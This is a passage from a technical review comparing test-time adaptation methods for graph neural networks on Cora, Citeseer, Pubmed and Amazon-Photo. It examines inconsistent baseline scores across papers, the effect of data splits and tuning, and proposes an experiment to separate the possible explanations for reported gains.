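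That information is useful only if complete neighbourhoods lead to good predictions. The generator learns to imitate the frozen network, so where neighbours point to the wrong class, it may add to the misleading signal. Results under changing homophily are mixed. When Bao and colleagues ran GraphPatcher on graphs whose homophily fell from 0.8 to 0.2, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 79.1% on the synthetic graph but fell from 65.7% to 63.0% on Syn-Cora.

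## Comparing the results across methods and benchmarks

With GPR as the backbone, GOAT scored 92.79% on the EERM version of Cora. This is a gain of 8.8 points over the 83.98% that Zhang and colleagues report for the unadapted GPR, but it would be a loss of 0.2 points against the 93.00% that Jin and colleagues had reported earlier on the same graphs. Reported scores for other methods differ in the same way, and some of these differences are larger than the gains being compared.

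### Which scores can be compared

The table lists each method's main experiments on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Amazon-Photo.

| Method | What it changes | Labels used at test time | Shift | Labels to predict | Backbones | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR-GNN | Weights, in training | None | Clustered labels | Real | APPNP, GCN, DGI | – |
| EERM | Weights, in training | None | Spurious features | Generated | GCN | 20 |
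| FRGNN | Features of labelled nodes | Training and validation | Clustered labels | Real | GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE, APPNP | 100 |
| GTrans | Features and edges | None | Spurious features | Generated | GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT, GPR | 10 |
| GTrans with training labels | Features and edges | Training | Random features | Real | GCN | 10 |
| GOAT | Features | None | Spurious features | Generated | GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT, GPR | 8 |
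| TTReFT | Hidden representations | None | Concept split by degree | Real | GCN | 5 |

GTrans and GOAT are the easiest pair to compare because they use the same test graphs and backbones, and neither uses labels at test time. SR-GNN and FRGNN address the same kind of shift, but only FRGNN uses known labels at test time.

The scores of GOAT (94.8%) and FRGNN (74.1%) with a GCN on Cora can't be compared directly because they come from different tests. GOAT was tested on artificial labels that the GCN had already seen for the same papers in training, while FRGNN was tested on the real subjects of papers outside the training set.

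None of these experiments compares FRGNN with GTrans. FRGNN cannot run on the EERM test graphs because they have no labelled nodes. GTrans could run on a graph with clustered labels, though the features in such a graph have not shifted.

The papers also vary different things between runs. FRGNN's 100 runs combine ten clustered training sets with ten random initialisations, so they include the effect of which nodes have labels. The GTrans and GOAT runs repeat the experiment on the same graphs with new random seeds.

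### Unadapted scores from two papers

Zhang and colleagues tested GTrans, so two papers report scores for both GTrans and the unadapted networks. All the scores are for the EERM versions of the graphs.

| Backbone and graph | Unadapted, Jin and colleagues | Unadapted, Zhang and colleagues | GTrans, Jin and colleagues | GTrans, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 91.59 | 93.92 | 94.66 | 94.76 |
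| GCN, Photo | 93.79 | 92.78 | 94.13 | 94.32 |
| GraphSAGE, Cora | 99.67 | 99.62 | 99.45 | 99.81 |
| GraphSAGE, Photo | 95.09 | 87.79 | 96.91 | 97.09 |
| GAT, Cora | 94.81 | 95.99 | 96.37 | 95.46 |
| GAT, Photo | 96.30 | 94.92 | 96.67 | 95.14 |
| GPR, Cora | 93.00 | 83.98 | 93.05 | 92.70 |
| GPR, Photo | 91.87 | 84.81 | 91.93 | 91.97 |

The two papers' unadapted scores differ by 3.7 points on average, but their GTrans scores differ by only 0.5. This is strange, because GTrans starts from the unadapted network. With GPR on Cora, GTrans gained 0.05 points in one paper and 8.7 in the other, but its final scores were nearly the same.

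The most likely explanation is that the GTrans scores in the GOAT paper come from better-trained networks than the unadapted scores beside them. Tent's results fit this explanation. With GraphSAGE on Photo, Tent scored 95.7% in one paper and 95.2% in the other, although the unadapted scores are 7.3 points apart. The pattern also appears on the transaction network Elliptic, where the unadapted GPR scores are 64.6 and 49.0 but the GTrans scores are 69.0 and 68.5.

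A single failed run cannot explain the low GPR score on Cora. If seven of the eight runs had scored 93%, the eighth would have had to score 21% to bring the average down to 84%, and the standard deviation would have been about 25 points rather than the reported 1.7.

The published settings do not explain the discrepancy either. Both papers report the same learning rate and weight decay for GPR, and the same depth and width for GraphSAGE. The only deliberate change was to GAT, which had 32 hidden units per attention head in the GTrans experiments and 8 in the GOAT experiments. Yet the unadapted GAT scores differ by less than 1.5 points.

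The GOAT paper also reports two different baseline results for the same GCN on Cora. The main table gives 93.92%, while a later table comparing GOAT with methods that train on the test graphs gives 91.59%, with the same standard deviation as in the GTrans paper. GOAT's gain is 0.9 points over the first baseline and 3.2 points over the second.

GOAT's average gain over the eight rows is 2.7 points when the baseline is Zhang and colleagues' unadapted scores, and about zero when it is Jin and colleagues'. The second figure shows how much the conclusion depends on the baseline, but it is not a proper estimate of GOAT's effect because it compares scores from different networks.

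A sound comparison tests the same trained network before and after correction. Suppose two networks score 90% and 94% before correction, and 90.4% and 94.3% after it. Their scores are about 4 points apart, but their gains are 0.4 and 0.3 points, so the correction has a small, consistent effect. Jin and colleagues used a paired t-test, which is applied to these gains. GTrans's gain was significant at the 10% level in five of the eight rows, including GAT on Photo, where it was only 0.4 points. The standard deviations alone would have suggested that this gain was noise. The test accounts only for randomness in training, so a different set of test graphs could give a different result.

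### EERM and SR-GNN outside their own papers

EERM beat ordinary training on Cora in its own paper but trailed the unadapted GCN by 4.4 points in Jin and colleagues' experiments. Jin and colleagues normalised the GCN's adjacency matrix, which the EERM paper did not, but this cannot fully explain the different results because EERM also trailed on Cora with the other three backbones. The largest deficit was 9.8 points, with GAT, whose attention weights always add up to 1. Tuning may also have contributed, since Jin and colleagues followed the EERM paper's instructions for its settings, which were chosen for a GCN without normalisation. On Photo, EERM was within about a point of the unadapted network with every backbone.

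Another possible cause is that the generated labels depend on the edges, so changing an edge can change what the right label would be. EERM trains on graphs with edited edges but keeps the old labels. DropEdge, a simpler method that deletes random edges during training, does the same and did even worse on Cora:

| Points below the unadapted network, Cora | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT | GPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
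| EERM | 4.4 | 0.9 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| DropEdge | 10.6 | 3.8 | 17.9 | 13.7 |

Both methods lost least with GraphSAGE and most with GAT, as one might expect if the losses share a cause. But the DropEdge figures are puzzling, because Jin and colleagues chose its deletion rate on the validation graph from a list that includes 0, which is ordinary training. Careful tuning should have kept DropEdge close to the unadapted network. Either the validation results predicted the test results poorly, or the training differed in some other way. If the training differed, the comparison with EERM may also be unfair.

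SR-GNN's scores with clustered labels also changed when another team ran it.

| Method and source | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted APPNP, Zhu and colleagues | 71.3 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Unadapted APPNP, Ding and colleagues | 73.3 | 64.1 | 63.3 |
| SR-GNN, Zhu and colleagues | 73.5 | 67.1 | 71.3 |
| SR-GNN, Ding and colleagues | 76.3 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| APPNP with FRGNN, Ding and colleagues | 78.1 | 66.7 | 65.7 |

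On Pubmed, SR-GNN scored 5.9 points lower in Ding and colleagues' experiments than in the paper that introduced it. Their training sets were probably no harder, because the unadapted APPNP scored almost the same in both papers. Chance is also an unlikely cause, because the standard error of their SR-GNN score would be only about 1.3 points even if all the variation came from the ten training sets.

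The backbone could explain the result on Pubmed, but not the results on both Pubmed and Cora. Ding and colleagues' table doesn't name a backbone for SR-GNN. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the GCN version scored 67.0% on Pubmed, much closer to Ding and colleagues' 65.4%, but only 69.6% on Cora, nearly 7 points below Ding and colleagues' figure.

Whether APPNP with FRGNN outperforms SR-GNN depends on which SR-GNN scores are used. It leads on all three graphs against the scores that Ding and colleagues report. Against those in the SR-GNN paper, it trails by 0.4 points on Citeseer and 5.6 on Pubmed, even though FRGNN uses 500 more labels than SR-GNN at test time.

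### How a new split changes the ranking

Shchur and colleagues showed in 2018 how much a random split can matter. They trained four networks on the standard split of each citation graph, then on another random split of the same size. The table lists the accuracy on the standard split first. MoNet is a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Network | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
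|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 → 79.0 | 69.5 → 68.6 | 79.0 → 69.5 |
| GAT | 82.8 → 77.9 | 71.0 → 67.7 | 77.0 → 69.5 |
| MoNet | 82.2 → 77.9 | 70.0 → 66.8 | 77.7 → 70.7 |
| GraphSAGE, max pooling | 77.4 → 74.5 | 67.0 → 63.1 | 76.6 → 70.3 |

GAT was best on Cora and Citeseer with the standard split, but the GCN was best on both with the new split. On Pubmed, the GCN fell from first place with the standard split to joint last with the new one, losing 9.5 points. This drop occurred without any deliberate distribution shift and was larger than FRGNN's gain on any graph with clustered labels.

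Repeating training on one split does not reveal this variation. On the standard split of Pubmed, the GCN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 points between initialisations, compared with 2.9 points over 100 splits with 20 initialisations each. Ding and colleagues report a similar contrast. With 20 random labels per class on Pubmed, their GCN scored 79.3% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points in one comparison, and 74.6% in another that averaged over ten splits.

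A few failed runs can also distort an average. GAT averaged 85.7% on Amazon-Photo, 5.5 points less than the GCN, although the median scores of the graph networks were very close. GAT's average was lower because it scored below 40% in 138 of its 2,000 runs. At that rate, about half of all ten-run experiments would include at least one such failure.

Sensitivity to the data split matters less when the same trained networks are scored before and after correction, because both scores share the split. It matters much more in comparisons between separately trained networks. On the EERM graphs, the random networks that generate the labels and spurious features play a similar role to the split. Jin and colleagues used the published set of these graphs, and the methods might rank differently on a new set.

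### Tuning without test labels

Correction methods need a learning rate and a number of steps. Suppose every feature is 0.4 too high and each step lowers it by 0.1. Four steps remove the shift, but ten leave the features 0.6 too low, further from the training data than they started. Accuracy would rise and then fall, but a user without test labels couldn't see this, and the surrogate loss may keep falling through all ten steps.

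GTrans's theorem does not solve this problem, because its safe step size depends on the test labels. GOAT can stop without labels, when its regularisation term no longer improves, but that term measures the size of the correction's embedding rather than accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also still tuned the stopping rule's patience, the learning rate and the loss weights on validation data.

Tuning is unusually easy on the EERM graphs because the validation graph differs from the test graphs only in its spurious features. A setting that works on the validation graph therefore has a good chance of working on the test graphs. A shop that moves its network to a new country would rarely have a labelled graph so similar to the new country's graph.

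A large search also raises the risk of choosing a setting by luck. Suppose no setting has a real effect, but each changes the validation score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the settings are independent, the best of GTrans's 90 combinations would appear to gain about 1.2 points, and the best of GOAT's 86,400 about 2.2. In practice, similar settings give similar results, so the apparent gain from luck is smaller. This gain would disappear on an unrelated test graph, but part of it could carry over to one that shares its nodes and labels with the validation graph.

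Both papers describe the tuning as quick. Based on Zhang and colleagues' timings on Photo, trying every GTrans combination once would take about three minutes. Trying every GOAT combination once would take five and a half days, so they presumably tried only some of them. In the one test they report without new tuning, which used random edges on Cora, GOAT still improved the networks. More tests like this would show what users without labels can expect.

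Medical imaging has a similar problem, and Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) address it in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* by running 20 methods under the same rules. Every method starts from the same backbone and has no access to the training data at test time. The task is to outline organs, tumours or other structures in seven kinds of image, including MRI, CT and ultrasound. In the MRI test, a network trained on 1,350 brain scans is tested on 60 from sub-Saharan Africa, where the scanners and patients differ.

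Yu and colleagues sort the methods into four groups, each of which has a counterpart on graphs:

- *Input methods* change the image, as GTrans and GOAT change node features.
- *Feature methods* change the hidden representations, as TTReFT does.
- *Output methods* adapt the network with a loss on its predictions, as Tent does.
- *Prior methods* use stable background knowledge, such as the usual shape of an organ. TSA's stored table of class shares is similar.

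No group of methods was best under all conditions. Input methods were more stable when the images differed only mildly in appearance, and several methods performed much worse when the hospitals or scanners differed greatly.

The ranking may not carry over to graphs, because patients' scans, unlike the nodes of a graph, are not linked by message passing. The size of the shift is a poor guide to GTrans's gains. The test graphs of Cora and Photo had shifted by similar amounts, as measured by central moment discrepancy (4.2 to 6.3 for Cora and 2.8 to 6.6 for Photo), but GTrans improved the GCN far more on Cora.

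The rules for evaluating methods at test time would transfer to graphs more easily. Yu and colleagues warn that earlier studies disagree on whether a method may carry statistics from one test sample to the next, and that some of those studies risk leaking training data or labels. On a graph, the rules would also have to cover messages from labelled nodes to test nodes, which FRGNN relies on.

### Gains and losses by kind of shift

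The next table counts comparisons between a corrected network and the unadapted one on citation and co-purchase data. Each combination of backbone and graph counts once per paper, and a difference of less than one point counts as a match. The figures for random features use 30% noisy nodes, and those for attacked edges cover five attack strengths.

| Shift | Method | Gained | Matched | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
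| Clustered labels | FRGNN | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Clustered labels | FRGNN, one class | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Random features | GTrans with training labels | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacked edges | GTrans with training labels | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Spurious features, generated labels | GTrans | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Spurious features, generated labels | GOAT | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Later papers | GTrans | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Later papers | GOAT | 4 | 0 | 0 |
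| Another country or collection | GTrans | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Concept split by degree | GTrans | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower homophily, altered edges | GTrans | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| New graphs for the pretrained GraphCLIP | GTrans | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Correction gained at least a point in 51 of the 79 comparisons, matched the unadapted network in 25 and lost at least a point in 3. Methods that use known labels at test time (the first four rows) did best, with 23 gains, 7 matches and no losses. With clustered labels, FRGNN improved all four backbones. On Cora the gains ranged from 3.9 points with GraphSAGE to 4.9 with the GCN, and the smallest gain on any graph was 0.2 points, with GraphSAGE on ogb-arxiv.

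Without known labels, there were 28 gains, 18 matches and 3 losses. Fifteen of the gains come from the GOAT paper, where the unadapted scores are doubtful. Leaving that paper out gives 13 gains, 10 matches and 2 losses. GOAT has 8 gains, 3 matches and 1 loss against the unadapted scores in its own paper. Against Jin and colleagues' unadapted scores, it would have 1 gain, 9 matches and 2 losses, and all four of its gains on later papers would shrink to less than a point.

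The count is probably biased towards correction for other reasons too. Researchers tend to publish methods that work, with results from datasets where they work. Both of GTrans's losses come from papers that used it as a baseline for a newer method. The count excludes the TTReFT paper, in which GTrans may have done harm, because its main table lacks the unadapted GCN.

The evidence on co-purchase data is limited. Only five comparisons use both real product categories and real edges. Two of these test one-class FRGNN and three test GTrans with GraphCLIP. Two of the five are gains, of 1.0 and 1.4 points, two are ties, and one is a loss of 3.0 points. All the larger gains on Amazon-Photo come from tests with artificial labels.

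### A test that would separate the explanations

A gain in these papers could come from the correction itself, from a badly trained baseline, from tuning, from extra labels or from the artificial labels of the EERM graphs. One experiment could tell these apart:

1. Train each backbone ten times on each training graph and save the weights. Start every correction method from the same saved networks.
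2. Run each method with one fixed setting for all graphs, then with the setting that does best on a labelled validation graph. Finally, use the test labels to find the best possible setting, as an upper limit.
3. Add simple controls: a random correction of the same size, and a single vector shared by all nodes. Where a method receives known labels, give the same labels to Correct and Smooth.
4. Repeat everything with new clustered training sets and with new random networks behind the EERM graphs.
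5. Build a second version of the EERM graphs with real labels. The random network that generates the spurious features would receive Cora's seven subjects instead of the ten artificial classes, and the training and test papers would be different.
6. For each saved network, count the predictions that the correction puts right and those that it spoils.

For the GPR result on Cora, the experiment should include networks that score about 93% before correction and others that score about 84%. If GOAT raises the weaker networks to 93% and leaves the stronger ones unchanged, it can make up for poor training but does little for a well-trained network. If it raises neither group, the 8.8-point gain came from the baseline.

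The other explanations also imply different results. If the gains come from tuning, they should shrink with the fixed setting. If the surrogate loss matters, a random correction of the same size should do worse than the optimised one. If the gains depend on artificial labels, they should disappear when the network predicts the papers' subjects instead.

Running GTrans on Cora would take only about 2.4 hours. It would have to correct the graph 28,800 times (4 backbones × 10 saved networks for each × 8 test graphs × 90 settings), at 0.3 seconds per correction. The experimenters would have to shorten the list of settings before running GOAT.
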